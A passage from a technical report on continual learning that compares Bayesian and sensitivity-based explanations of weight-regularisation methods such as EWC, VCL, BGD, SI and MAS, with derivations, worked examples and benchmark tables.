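As β approaches zero, the precision grows without limit and q narrows to a point. The average curvature under q becomes the curvature at the mean, which the Laplace approximation uses. The penalty stays finite because β also multiplies the KL term and cancels the 1/β in the precision. If the first task has curvature 10 and β is 0.01, the stored precision is about 1,000, but the penalty's strength is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. In this limit, the penalty matches online EWC's with λ and γ both equal to 1, except that it uses the exact curvature instead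 of the Fisher information.

β controls how far from the mean the curvature is measured. As β increases, the measurement goes from describing the immediate surroundings of the mean accurately to describing the broader shape of the posterior. Loo and colleagues used values between 0.05 and 0.2 in their experiments, which are closer to EWC than to VCL.

The derivation sets λ to 1, but online EWC usually works best with λ between 10 and 1,000. Loo and colleagues interpret a large λ as "tempering", which sharpens the old posterior by raising it to a power, and they cite other work in which Bayesian neural networks predict better with a sharpened posterior. Tempering fits λ into the formulas but doesn't explain why old data should get a hundred times the weight that the derivation gives it.

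Their paper also describes one way VCL wastes capacity. When a task doesn't need a hidden unit, the KL term pulls the unit's incoming weights back to their wide prior, and their randomness adds noise to the network. Training removes the noise by making the unit's bias, a constant added to its input, so negative that the unit shuts off. The bias ends up with a low variance even though no task needs that setting, so later tasks can hardly move it and the unit stays off.

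The proposed remedy is a FiLM layer, which rescales and shifts each unit's output using a small set of numbers for each task. A task can then switch off a unit for itself without disabling it for others. In *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, combining FiLM layers with weight variances reached 90.9% accuracy on a sequence of handwritten-symbol tasks with only 16 training examples per class. HAT, the best method without weight variances, reached 82.6%. HAT also has task-specific parameters, so those alone don't explain the lead, and we would expect a record of uncertainty to help most on small datasets. However, FiLM layers need the task label at test time.

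### A new prior with every batch

VCL must be told when a task ends, because q then becomes the prior for the next task. Bayes' rule also allows updates within a task, with each mini-batch (the small group of examples used in one training step) treated as its own dataset. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) built Bayesian Gradient Descent (BGD) on this idea in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*. Their later method, FOO-VB, extends BGD to Gaussians in which the weights can be correlated.

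The update comes from minimising the batch's average loss plus the KL term. Let g be the gradient of the batch's loss at a random draw μ + σε. Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives

E[g] + (μ − m)/v = 0, so μ = m − v E[g]

The mean moves by minus the old variance times the average gradient. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

E[gε] + σ/v − 1/σ = 0

E[gε] measures curvature. Close to the mean, g is roughly the slope at μ plus bσε. Multiplying by ε and averaging removes the slope, because ε averages zero, and leaves bσ, because ε² averages one. Substituting bσ into the equation gives 1/σ² = 1/v + b again. The learner estimates curvature from how the gradient changes when it perturbs the weights, without computing second derivatives. The variance shrinks where the curvature is positive, as it is around a minimum, and grows where the curvature is negative,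 which helps the learner leave places that are not minima.

Both averages are taken over the new posterior, which the learner doesn't yet know. BGD therefore evaluates them at the old mean and variance, takes one step per batch, and adds an adjustable learning rate η:

μ ← μ − ησ² E[g]

σ ← σ√(1 + (½σE[gε])²) − ½σ²E[gε]

For a given E[gε], σ is the positive solution of the variance equation. The method stores two numbers per weight, while online EWC needs three during training: the current weight, its anchor and its importance.

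BGD needs no task boundaries because it applies the same update at every step. EWC must be paused at the end of each task to measure the Fisher information and move its anchor. BGD's means and variances already reflect the old task when the data change, so the same update works whether the change is sudden, gradual or unannounced.

Zeno and colleagues tested this on permuted MNIST, with each permutation blending gradually into the next. After ten permutations, the diagonal version of FOO-VB averaged about 94%, and a Kronecker-factored version lost less than one percentage point over the sequence. With abrupt but unannounced switches and a smaller network, the diagonal version reached about 88% and the Kronecker-factored version lost about two points. As with the Laplace penalties, accounting for interactions between weights helped, but it required 2,500 random draws of the weights at each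 step, compared with 10 for the diagonal version. Zeno and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its average accuracy on all ten tasks, which a learner on an unlabelled stream could not do.

The variances changed as the argument from surplus weights would suggest. All the standard deviations started at 0.047. After the first permutation, most were still close to that value, but a small fraction had fallen far below it. That fraction grew with each new task.

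BGD did much worse on the class-incremental version of Split MNIST, where it scored 19.64%, no better than a network with no protection against forgetting. Zeno and colleagues then trained only the output units for digits in the current batch, which stops each new pair from pushing down the outputs for earlier digits. This raised BGD to 46.34% and plain gradient descent to 52.71%, so the gain came from the change in how the outputs were trained, and the variances added nothing.

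### A slow rate is not a penalty

A small variance and a strong penalty both make a weight move slowly. They protect it in the same way when each piece of data counts once, but not when a network trains on the same data many times, as networks usually do.

The first weight in the earlier example has old mean 0 and old precision 100, and the new loss has curvature 10 and its minimum at 1. The penalised objective is lowest at 10/110 ≈ 0.09, and more training does not change that. If we remove the penalty and use the old variance, 1/100, as a fixed learning rate, each full-gradient step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so the old precision slows the weight but does not change where it converges. The first step takes the weight to 0.1, close to the penalised minimum, but after 50 steps it has reached 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

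Shrinking the variance on every pass is better, but it doesn't solve the problem. If each pass counts as new evidence, the precision rises by 10 each time and reaches 600 after 50 passes. The mean is then 500/600 = 0.83, because the same data have counted 50 times. (BGD moves the mean before it shrinks the variance, which gives about 0.84.)

| Rule | Weight after 50 passes | Weight after endless passes |
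|---|---|---|
| Penalty from the old posterior, fully minimised | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fixed rate of 1/100, no penalty | 0.995 | 1 |
| Variance shrinks on every pass, no penalty | 0.83 | 1 |

If the 50 steps instead used 50 different batches, each with a fiftieth of the evidence, the precision would end at 110 and the mean at 0.09. So the variance-scaled step includes the correct penalty only when the learner sees each example once.

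In one of their comparisons on permuted MNIST, Zeno and colleagues trained for 300 passes per task, because a single step per batch does not bring the network close enough to a solution. Despite this repetition, BGD performed about as well as VCL and SI. Some of its standard deviations stayed above zero even after 5,000 passes over MNIST, perhaps because a network's loss is nearly flat along many weights. MESU, a later method by Bonnet and colleagues, uses deliberate forgetting to counter the overconfidence that repetition causes.

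The same problem applies to uncertainty-guided continual learning (UCB), the method that Ebrahimi and colleagues proposed. UCB trains a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and when a task ends it multiplies the learning rate of each mean by its standard deviation:

new rate = old rate × σ

The learning rate depends on the standard deviation rather than the variance, so the two weights in the earlier example would differ tenfold in speed instead of a hundredfold. But the reductions compound across tasks, so a weight whose σ stays at 0.05 learns 20 times more slowly on the second task and 400 times more slowly on the third. UCB also keeps the same zero-centred prior for every task instead of using the old posterior as the new prior. It is therefore not strictly sequential Bayesian updating, and nothing pulls the weights towards their earlier values.

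UCB still averaged 84.04% on a sequence of eight image datasets, including faces, traffic signs and house numbers, almost the same as the 84.1% from joint training. The same kind of Bayesian network without the rate adjustment scored 43.09%, and EWC scored 50.68%. The comparison with the unadjusted network is the most informative because it isolates the effect of adjusting the rates. Each dataset had its own head, and training on a dataset stopped when the loss levelled off, which limited how far the slow weights could drift.

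Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested UCB on Split MNIST with a single head and no task label, and reported 98.7% accuracy. But the unadjusted network scored 98.1% in the same test. Other groups find about 20% for unprotected networks on the class-incremental version, so Ebrahimi and colleagues' test was probably much easier. The difference was clearer on the eight datasets, where UCB scored 76.8% and the unadjusted network scored 47.6%.

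### Using the old posterior to shape the step

A learner can use both a penalty and a variance-scaled step. In *Natural continual learning* (2021), Kao, Jensen and colleagues argue that it should, because the path the weights take during training matters as well as where they end up. EWC's penalty has zero gradient at the start of a new task, so training first follows the new task's gradient alone, even if this changes weights that the old tasks need. The penalty pulls those weights back only after they have moved.

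Kao and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks and two weights. When both losses are quadratic, gradient descent on the penalised objective forgets the first task and then recovers it. When the second task's loss has an extra dip, gradient descent can settle where the network has permanently forgotten the first task. This can happen even though the Gaussian describes the first task's posterior exactly, so a better approximation would not prevent it.

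Their method, natural continual learning (NCL), looks for the step that most improves the penalised objective, subject to a limit on the step's length. It measures length with the old precision matrix Λ, so a change along a direction that the old tasks have fixed firmly counts as long, and a change along a loose direction counts as short. The resulting update is

θ ← θ − γ[Λ⁻¹g + (θ − μ)]

where g is the gradient of the new loss, μ holds the old means and γ is a learning rate. The old covariance Λ⁻¹ scales the gradient, and the term θ − μ pulls the weights back. At a resting point the bracket is zero, and multiplying it by Λ gives g + Λ(θ − μ) = 0, which is also the condition for a resting point of the penalised objective. In the one-weight example, NCL with γ = 0.1 is at 0.09 after 50 steps and stays there.

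Kao and colleagues approximate Λ with Kronecker factors. This allows a direct comparison with the Kronecker-factored penalty of Ritter and colleagues, which uses the same form of objective and the same approximation but a standard optimiser. Another method, orthogonal weight modification (OWM), uses no penalty and blocks weight changes along the directions of past inputs. The table shows average accuracy without task labels at test time. Split CIFAR-100 has ten tasks, each with ten classes of small photographs.

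| Method | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 59.47% | 19.88% | 18.42% | 7.71% |
| Online EWC | 63.44% | 20.08% | 19.97% | 7.74% |
| Kronecker-factored penalty | 67.86% | 19.99% | 26.57% | 7.59% |
| OWM | 87.46% | 80.73% | 28.51% | 29.23% |
| NCL, standard prior | 84.90% | 47.49% | 32.81% | 16.63% |
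| NCL, tuned prior | 91.48% | 69.31% | 38.79% | 26.36% |
| Joint training | 98.69% | 98.32% | 46.85% | 49.78% |

NCL does much better than the Kronecker-factored penalty, mainly because of how it moves the weights. On class-incremental Split MNIST, the penalty alone was useless, while NCL reached 69.31%. OWM did better still in both class-incremental columns, even though it doesn't pull the weights towards their old values. Kao and colleagues show that OWM's projection itself approximates the old covariance. Shaping the step therefore seems to matter more than the penalty in these experiments, at least for the amount of training they involved. The one-weight example suggests that OWM would eventually drift if its projection allowed even a little movement along protected directions.

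The tuned prior also weakens the Bayesian interpretation of NCL. The standard prior gives each weight a variance of 1 before the first task, but the tuned variances for Split MNIST were 10⁷ in the domain-incremental case and 10⁹ in the class-incremental case. Taken literally, the larger variance means that weights in the tens of thousands are quite likely before any data arrive. Kao and colleagues chose these values by searching for the best performance, so the prior acts as a tuned hyperparameter, much like λ in EWC. NCL also requires known task boundaries during training and must estimate and invert a large matrix.

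### Why Adam's rates do not carry a posterior

Most networks already train with a separate learning rate for each weight. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the weight by the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient, so a weight with large recent gradients takes small steps relative to their size. This resembles the Bayesian update, so one might expect Adam to protect old tasks without modification.

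Adam also adapts each weight's learning rate, but its running average of squared gradients gradually loses information about old tasks. With Adam's usual setting, the influence of an old squared gradient is multiplied by 0.999 at each step. After 5,000 steps on a new task, gradients from the old task have less than 1% of their original influence. A posterior precision is a sum over all past data, so a new task adds to it without erasing the information from earlier tasks.

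Adam's averages also don't measure precision. In the two-weight example, both gradients are zero once training reaches the minimum of the old tasks' loss. If training stayed there, Adam's averages would fall towards zero for both weights, even though one has precision 100 and the other has precision 1. Adam also doesn't store the weights' values from the end of the old tasks, so it can't pull the weights back towards them.

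A strong penalty (large λ) can supply some of the missing information because its gradient dominates Adam's averages. Adam then takes smaller steps for weights with high precision from earlier tasks and begins to behave like NCL. Kao and colleagues propose this as one reason EWC-style methods need a λ far above 1.

*Natural continual learning* tested the idea on a recurrent network that learned six tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments, each requiring it to report the direction of a stimulus. The Kronecker-factored penalty failed with λ = 1, but with λ between 100 and 1,000 it could match the methods that shape the step. An experiment in the appendix kept λ = 1 in the gradient and used a large λ only in the average of squared gradients. This was enough to overcome the forgetting, and doing the reverse helped less. A large λ therefore seems to work partly by slowing learning in the right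 weights. This explanation is more concrete than tempering, and it casts doubt on interpreting λ as how much old data should count.

Foster and Brintrup (2023), in *Towards Robust Continual Learning With Bayesian Adaptive Moment Regularization*, combined Adam with BGD. They suspected that BGD forgets because it converges slowly, which leaves the variances large for much of training. Their method, BAdam, keeps BGD's rule for the variance and changes the rule for the mean:

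μ ← μ − ησ² × (Adam's average gradient)/√(Adam's average squared gradient)

(The actual rule also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) On class-incremental Split MNIST, BAdam reached 41% accuracy, while BGD, EWC, SI and VCL stayed near 20%. It also reached 41% when tasks overlapped, there were no task labels, and training was limited to one pass over the data. On a version with pictures of clothing, it scored 31% against about 21% for BGD and EWC, though its advantage shrank in the single-pass test.

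This is an improvement for methods that store no examples, but 41% is far below what joint training achieves. It is also below the 52.71% that Zeno and colleagues got from plain gradient descent by restricting which outputs it trained, although the two experiments used different training lengths. BAdam's step is also no longer a Bayesian update. Because BAdam divides by the gradient's recent size, gradients of 10 and 1,000 lead to the same first step, whereas the derivation requires a step proportional to the gradient. Foster and Brintrup also found the results fairly sensitive to the initial standard deviation, which suggests that σ is partly acting as an ordinary learning rate.

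### Synapses with error bars

Brains learn continually without losing most of what they know, and some neuroscientists think that synapses, the connections between neurons, may keep track of uncertainty. In *Synaptic plasticity as Bayesian inference*, Aitchison, Jegminat and colleagues (2021) propose that each synapse estimates its best strength along with an error bar, and learns faster when the error bar is wide. BGD applies the same principle to the weights of a neural network.

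Aitchison and colleagues add a separate hypothesis about how a synapse could communicate its uncertainty. When a neuron fires repeatedly, the responses it produces through a single synapse vary in size. They suggest that this variation reflects the width of the synapse's error bar, so that a more uncertain synapse produces more variable responses. VCL does something similar when it draws each weight at random from q.

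A synapse whose input neuron fires often receives more evidence about its proper strength, so the two hypotheses together predict that its responses will vary less relative to their average size. Aitchison and colleagues found this pattern in recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The evidence is indirect, because frequent firing could reduce variability for reasons unrelated to inference. A stronger test would measure both learning rates and variability at the same synapses and check whether the more variable ones change faster.

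Other findings also fit the idea of selective protection. Kao and colleagues cite experiments in which a subset of synapses became more stable after learning. In their own networks, the activity patterns for a task similarly stayed almost unchanged while the network learned up to 13 more tasks. When they trained a network with replay instead, its performance depended only on keeping the right outputs, and the activity patterns behind them kept drifting. Recordings from animals have shown both stable and drifting activity, so brains may protect individual synapses in some circuits and rehearse old experiences in others.

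## The case that the penalty works by measuring sensitivity, not by Bayesian inference

EWC uses the posterior only to assign each weight an importance value, and the same quadratic penalty works with importance values from any other source. Within a year of EWC, two groups had proposed importance measures that did not use Bayes' rule, and their methods reduced forgetting about as well as EWC did. Sceptics conclude that the penalty works when the importance values identify the weights that old behaviour depends on, whether or not those values approximate a posterior.

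### Importance without a posterior

Synaptic intelligence (SI), which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, credits each weight with its share of the fall in the loss. At every training step, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the distance the weight moves. SI adds up weight i's part of this sum over the whole task and reverses the sign. The result, ωᵢ, is the amount by which that weight's movement lowered the loss. The importance is then

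Ωᵢ = ωᵢ/(Δᵢ² + ξ)

where Δᵢ is the distance between the weight's values at the start and end of the task, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is c Σᵢ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², with c as its strength.

Dividing a weight's credit by the squared distance it moved gives a measure of curvature. Suppose a weight's loss is ½aw² and training moves the weight in small steps from a distance d to the minimum. The loss falls by ½ad², so Ω is a/2, and with c = 1 the penalty equals the old loss exactly. The Laplace approximation gives the same penalty here. In a real network the curvature varies along the path, and Zenke and colleagues expected no simple relation between Ω and the curvature.

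Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) took a more direct approach in *Memory Aware Synapses* (MAS). Their importance measure is

Ωᵢ = average over inputs x of |∂‖F(x)‖²/∂θᵢ|

where F(x) is the vector of the network's outputs and ‖F(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. A weight is important if a small change in it alters this sum a lot. Aljundi and colleagues contrast this with EWC, which they describe as measuring how uncertain each weight is. MAS needs no labels, so a network can keep measuring importance after training, on whatever inputs it meets in use. Their example is a surveillance camera that always films under the same conditions and can afford to forget how to handle others.

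In a model that predicts labels from inputs, these unlabelled inputs provide no evidence about the weights, so Bayesian inference should leave the posterior unchanged. They are still useful for measuring sensitivity, because they show which outputs the network needs to preserve.

The Fisher information approximates the posterior's precision, but it also measures sensitivity, because changing weight i by a small amount δ shifts the network's predictions by a KL divergence of about ½Fᵢδ². EWC's success is therefore consistent with both views. Importance measures that track sensitivity but estimate precision badly provide better evidence.

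### SI and MAS as square roots of the Fisher information

Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, showed that SI does not work for the reason its designers gave. SI is meant to multiply each weight's change by the gradient of the full loss, but to save time it reuses the gradient of the mini-batch that produced the change. Let g be the full gradient and σ the mini-batch's random error. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the intended product is g(g + σ), which averages g². SI instead computes (g + σ)², which averages g² plus the variance of the error. On permuted MNIST, this unintended part was five to six times as large as the intended part. Zenke and colleagues had warned that noise would inflate the importances, and suggested compensating with a smaller penalty strength, c.

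Adam divides each step by √v, where v is its running average of squared gradients, so SI adds up terms proportional to (g + σ)²/√v. Benzing argues that their sum is roughly proportional to v/√v = √v. Since v is a rough estimate of the diagonal Fisher information, the noise helps SI approximate the Fisher's square root. MAS also approximates this square root, but for a different reason. When a network is confident, the MAS importance is nearly proportional to the average absolute gradient. For bell-shaped gradients centred near zero, this is proportional to the square root of the average squared gradient. The measured correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher was about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on small photographs.

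Benzing then compared the measures on ten permutations of MNIST and on six image tasks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a separate output head for each task. One variant of SI used two independent mini-batches to remove the noise term. Another kept only the noise by multiplying each parameter update by the difference between two mini-batch gradients.

| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-10/100 |
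|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, noise removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| SI, noise only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The noise-only version of SI did as well as the original, though it should have been useless if SI worked by crediting weights for lowering the loss. Benzing also predicted that larger batches would harm SI because they contain less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, SI's accuracy fell to 96.2% and 70.0%, while a measure based directly on √v and corrected for batch size stayed at 97.1% and 74.4%.

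These results partly support the Bayesian account, since they connect two rival methods to the Fisher, which EWC derives from the posterior. But they also show that the square root of the Fisher works as well as the Fisher, even though the root is a poor estimate of precision. If the Fisher gives two weights importances of 100 and 1, its root gives them 10 and 1. Benzing found a Bayesian argument for the root, in which the learner is also uncertain where the best weights lie, but that argument requires larger gradients than those in these experiments.

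The two-weight example from the start of the report suggests why such a large distortion can do so little damage. The table gives the combined loss on the old and new tasks with each kind of penalty set to its best overall strength.

| Penalty | Strength on each weight | Final weights | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to precision | 100 and 1 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 5.0 |
| Proportional to its square root | About 60 and 6 | 0.14 and 0.63 | 5.6 |
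| Uniform | 50.5 and 50.5 | 0.17 and 0.17 | 8.3 |
| None | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 50.5 |

The square root ranks the weights correctly but badly distorts their ratio, yet it performs almost as well once the overall strength is tuned. The uniform penalty does noticeably worse. Benzing found the same ordering on permuted MNIST, where a uniform penalty reached 88% and a measure based on the size of each weight stayed below 95%. But every sensible measure scores about 97% on that benchmark, so it can't show whether the importance values are accurate precisions.

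A result in Kutalev (2022), *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, is harder to explain on either view. On permuted MNIST, the Fisher, MAS and SI importances correlated above 0.75 with one another in every layer. A fourth measure, the total signal that has passed through each connection, correlated with them at about 0.6 in the input layer and negatively in the output layer. Yet Kutalev reports that it prevents forgetting about as well as the other three. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because the input layer holds more than four-fifths of this network's weights and the output layer only about 1,500.

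### Several estimates under one name

Published results for "EWC" also differ in how they compute the Fisher information. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compares several common ways of computing it:

- The exact version computes a squared gradient for every possible label and weights it by the network's predicted probability. This is expensive with many classes, though a random subset of the inputs reduces the cost.
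- The sampled version draws one label per input from those probabilities. It is right on average but noisy.
- The empirical Fisher uses the label in the training data.
- The batched version also uses the training labels, but squares the combined gradient of a whole mini-batch.

The batched version is probably the most common, because two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it. It averages the gradients in a batch before squaring, so gradients of different examples partly cancel. Benzing derives that, near a minimum, the squared average gradient of a batch of b examples is about 1/b of the empirical Fisher, so a batch of 128 shrinks the importances about 128-fold.

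Van de Ven ran EWC with each version on two five-task benchmarks with separate heads, using 30 random seeds and the best λ for each version.

| Estimate of the Fisher | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all training data | 99.12% | 84.91% |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% |
| Sampled labels | 99.12% | 83.77% |
| Empirical | 99.12% | 83.28% |
| Batched, 128 examples | 99.11% | 83.38% |
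| No penalty | 85.41% | 69.53% |

On Split MNIST the versions differed only in the λ they needed, which was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one. A λ copied from another paper can therefore be badly wrong. On Split CIFAR-10 the exact version did best, beating the empirical one by 1.6 points, but each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so that lead is suggestive at best. Even the crudest estimate gained nearly 14 points over training without a penalty, which again favours the view that approximate importance is enough.

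### When a well-learned example stops counting

The empirical Fisher has a more serious problem than noise. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and gives the correct one probability p. It computes p from a logit, a raw score that can take any value. The log-probability of the correct answer has gradient 1 − p with respect to the logit, and that of the wrong answer has gradient −p. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct answer, so this example's contribution to every weight's importance contains the factor

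(1 − p)²

The true Fisher averages over both answers, using the network's own probabilities:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The true Fisher's factor, p(1 − p), is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit. When p rises from 0.6 to 0.99, this factor falls about 24-fold, from 0.24 to 0.0099. The empirical factor, (1 − p)², falls 1,600-fold, from 0.16 to 0.0001. An example that the network has learned well therefore almost disappears from the empirical Fisher, and a larger λ can't restore the balance because it multiplies every example's contribution equally.

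The two versions would agree if the network were right exactly as often as its confidence implied. Among a hundred examples predicted with 0.99 confidence, one would then have the other label and contribute 0.98, raising the average to 0.0099. But networks often fit every training label, in which case no example makes that large contribution. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the conditions for agreement are unlikely to hold in practice and that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature.

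The same arithmetic shows why sampling labels is noisy. When the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, about one draw in a hundred picks a wrong answer, and those rare draws supply 99% of the estimate. This may be why van de Ven got slightly better accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 from the exact Fisher on 500 examples than from sampling one label for every training example.

Researchers noticed parts of the problem early. Zenke and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the empirical Fisher is zero at the minimum of a quadratic loss, however steep the loss is around it. Aljundi and colleagues cited the near-zero gradients at a minimum as a reason to measure changes in the network's outputs instead of changes in the loss.

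### Logits reversal

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) proposes a repair called EWC-DR, which reverses the sign of every logit only while computing importance. With two possible answers, a network that gave the correct one a probability of 0.99 is then treated as giving it 0.01, so the gradient is large. The factor (1 − p)² becomes p², which rises from 0.36 at p = 0.6 to 0.98 at p = 0.99.

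Liu and Chang also criticise MAS for what they call redundant protection. When MAS measures logits, it gives high importance to a class with a very negative logit, even though making that logit somewhat less negative would hardly change the predicted probabilities. Their formula does not fully solve this problem. If one wrong class has a logit far below all the others, reversal gives that class almost all the probability, and its output weights get about as much importance as those of the correct class. The formula works as intended when the reversed probability is spread over many wrong classes.

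They tested EWC-DR on class-incremental sequences without stored examples, training an 18-layer image network from scratch. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes at the end of two such sequences. In one, the network learned 50 classes first, then five at a time. In the other, it learned ten at a time throughout.

| Method | 50 classes, then ten steps of five | Ten steps of ten |
|---|---|---|
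| EWC | 5.76% | 10.60% |
| Online EWC | 16.12% | 12.78% |
| SI | 4.80% | 9.10% |
| MAS | 13.72% | 24.36% |
| EWC-DR | 58.94% | 35.02% |

The left column shows a 53-point gain for EWC-DR over EWC, but a network that learned the initial classes perfectly and nothing afterwards would score 50% on that sequence. The even split is a better test of continual learning, and EWC-DR led EWC by 24 points and MAS by 11 on it. With 20 equal steps on a 200-class dataset, its lead over online EWC was about one point (12.09% against 10.95%).

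EWC-DR also helped a pretrained model that learned four tasks combining images and text. Final average accuracy was 52.59%, compared with 42.99% for EWC. The two methods learned each new task almost equally well, so the improvement did not come from simply blocking new learning.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about EWC as Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived it. Liu and Chang define EWC's importance with training labels, which makes it the empirical Fisher. They also built their image experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that van de Ven found to square batch gradients, so their baseline may have both problems. A comparison with the exact Fisher would show how much of the gain depends on reversing the logits.

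### Level-set normalisation

Wiest (2026) avoids the posterior altogether in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*. The derivation starts from the requirement that new training should leave the loss on each old example unchanged. If the weights move by δ, the loss on example n changes by about gₙ·δ, where gₙ is that example's gradient. Squaring this and averaging over examples gives

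average of (gₙ·δ)² = δᵀ(average of gₙgₙᵀ)δ

The matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher, so EWC with the empirical Fisher follows from a goal that involves no probability distribution over weights. This is the clearest mathematical support for the sensitivity view.

The derivation also explains the vanishing importance. Close to a well-fitted example the loss is nearly flat, so even a sizeable change in the outputs barely alters it at first. Wiest therefore proposes to penalise how far the outputs move away from the set of outputs that have the same loss, called a level set. On a map, this is like measuring the distance to a contour line instead of the change in height. The distance is roughly the change in height divided by the slope. If rₙ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, weight i's importance becomes

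average of gₙ,ᵢ²/(‖rₙ‖² + τ)

In the two-answer example, gₙ,ᵢ² and ‖rₙ‖² both contain the factor (1 − p)², so it cancels and the 0.6 and 0.99 examples count equally. The small constant τ prevents division by zero, and Wiest sets it to one hundredth of the median ‖rₙ‖². Examples whose ‖rₙ‖² is far smaller than τ still lose their influence.

Normalisation also limits the effect of wrong labels. An example the network gets wrong has a large loss gradient and can dominate the empirical Fisher. In a small network trained with 5% of its labels flipped, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% after normalisation.

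In the main test, a pretrained vision model learned the 200 classes of the ImageNet-R image dataset in ten steps of 20. Training changed only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the frozen model. Wiest rescaled each method's importances to the same mean, chose λ for each method from five values on separate validation data, and tested both methods on the same ten class orders. This design removes differences in overall scale and leaves only differences in how importance is distributed over weights. Normalisation raised final accuracy from 64.16% to 66.16%, a gain of 2.00 points with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 3.07. Training without protection reached 28.08%, and joint training reached 81.99%.

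So most of the benefit came from having any Fisher-like penalty, and correcting its weighting added a little more. That added gain is somewhat uncertain, because both methods did best at the largest λ searched and might rank differently with a stronger penalty. In a single validation run, raising τ to the full median, which brings back some of the old weighting, improved accuracy by another 2.6 points, so counting every example equally may not be the best choice.

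On a sequence of language tasks, normalisation did not improve on EWC, scoring 56.92% against 57.03%. Training without any penalty scored 56.97%, so protecting weights gave no benefit that a better importance measure could increase.

Wiest also ran EWC-DR on ImageNet-R, in a separate comparison that chose settings by the reported scores. It reached 56.87%, below EWC's 59.81%, though it had a large lead in Liu and Chang's experiments. The amount of training may explain the difference. Liu and Chang trained for 180 to 200 passes on each set of classes, enough to fit most examples very well, while Wiest trained for two. If this explanation is right, vanishing importance is mainly a problem for networks that have fitted their training data almost perfectly.

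### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept much of this criticism and still defend the Bayesian argument for the penalty. EWC's derivation calls for the true Fisher, so the 1,600-fold drop is a fault of the empirical Fisher used in its place. The true Fisher still drops 24-fold, but this is correct locally because the loss curves less around a confident prediction. The mistake is to rely on that curvature far from the point where the learner measured it.

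Suppose the old data contain the same input 100 times, with one label on 99 copies and the other label on the last. The best prediction gives the common label a probability of 0.99, a logit of about 4.6, and the curvature there is 0.0099. If new training lowers the logit by 0.5, the average loss rises by 0.0015, and the quadratic penalty gives 0.0012. If the logit falls by 5, the network's answer changes and the loss rises by 0.86, but the penalty gives only 0.12. The exact posterior would include the full loss, so it would penalize the larger change much more strongly than the Gaussian does.

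On this account, level-set normalisation and logits reversal both compensate for a Gaussian that is too flat at a distance, but neither measures how far away the steep part begins. A prediction at 0.99 can lose 4.6 units of logit before the answer changes, whereas one at 0.6 can lose only 0.4, so a confident example has more room to move. The true Fisher may overestimate that room, but level-set normalisation does not account for it, and logits reversal protects the confident example more than the uncertain one. A method closer to Bayes' rule would measure curvature over a wider region, as variational continual learning does when it averages over its approximate posterior.

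Wiest's test on ImageNet-R estimated the true Fisher only by sampling labels. That estimate reached 64.77%, between the empirical Fisher and the normalised version. Adding the exact Fisher would help separate the two explanations. If it matched the normalised version, replacing the empirical Fisher would be enough to explain the gain. If it scored lower, confident examples would seem to need more protection than their local curvature provides.

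## The case for remembering outputs or examples instead of weights

Even good importance values only describe the network's weights, but users care about its outputs. Some researchers therefore keep the outputs steady on a few chosen inputs, or train again on old examples, which leaves the weights freer to change.

*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (Pan, Swaroop et al., 2020) points out that the exact values of the weights don't really matter, because different settings can compute the same function. One example is a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁w₂x. Both weights are 1 after the old task, and the old data consist of the input x = 1 with the label 1. The table compares two moves of equal length from these weights, leaving out the factor ½ in each penalty.

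| New weights | Diagonal penalty | Penalty with the full curvature | Squared change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 and 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 4 |

The first move leaves the output at 1 and the second triples it, yet the diagonal penalty is the same for both. Using the full curvature gives them different penalties, but it still penalises the harmless move and underestimates the harm of the other. A penalty on changes in the output itself measures both correctly. In a larger network, it would directly protect the function only at the inputs it covers, so the choice of inputs matters.

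### The old data as prior or as likelihood

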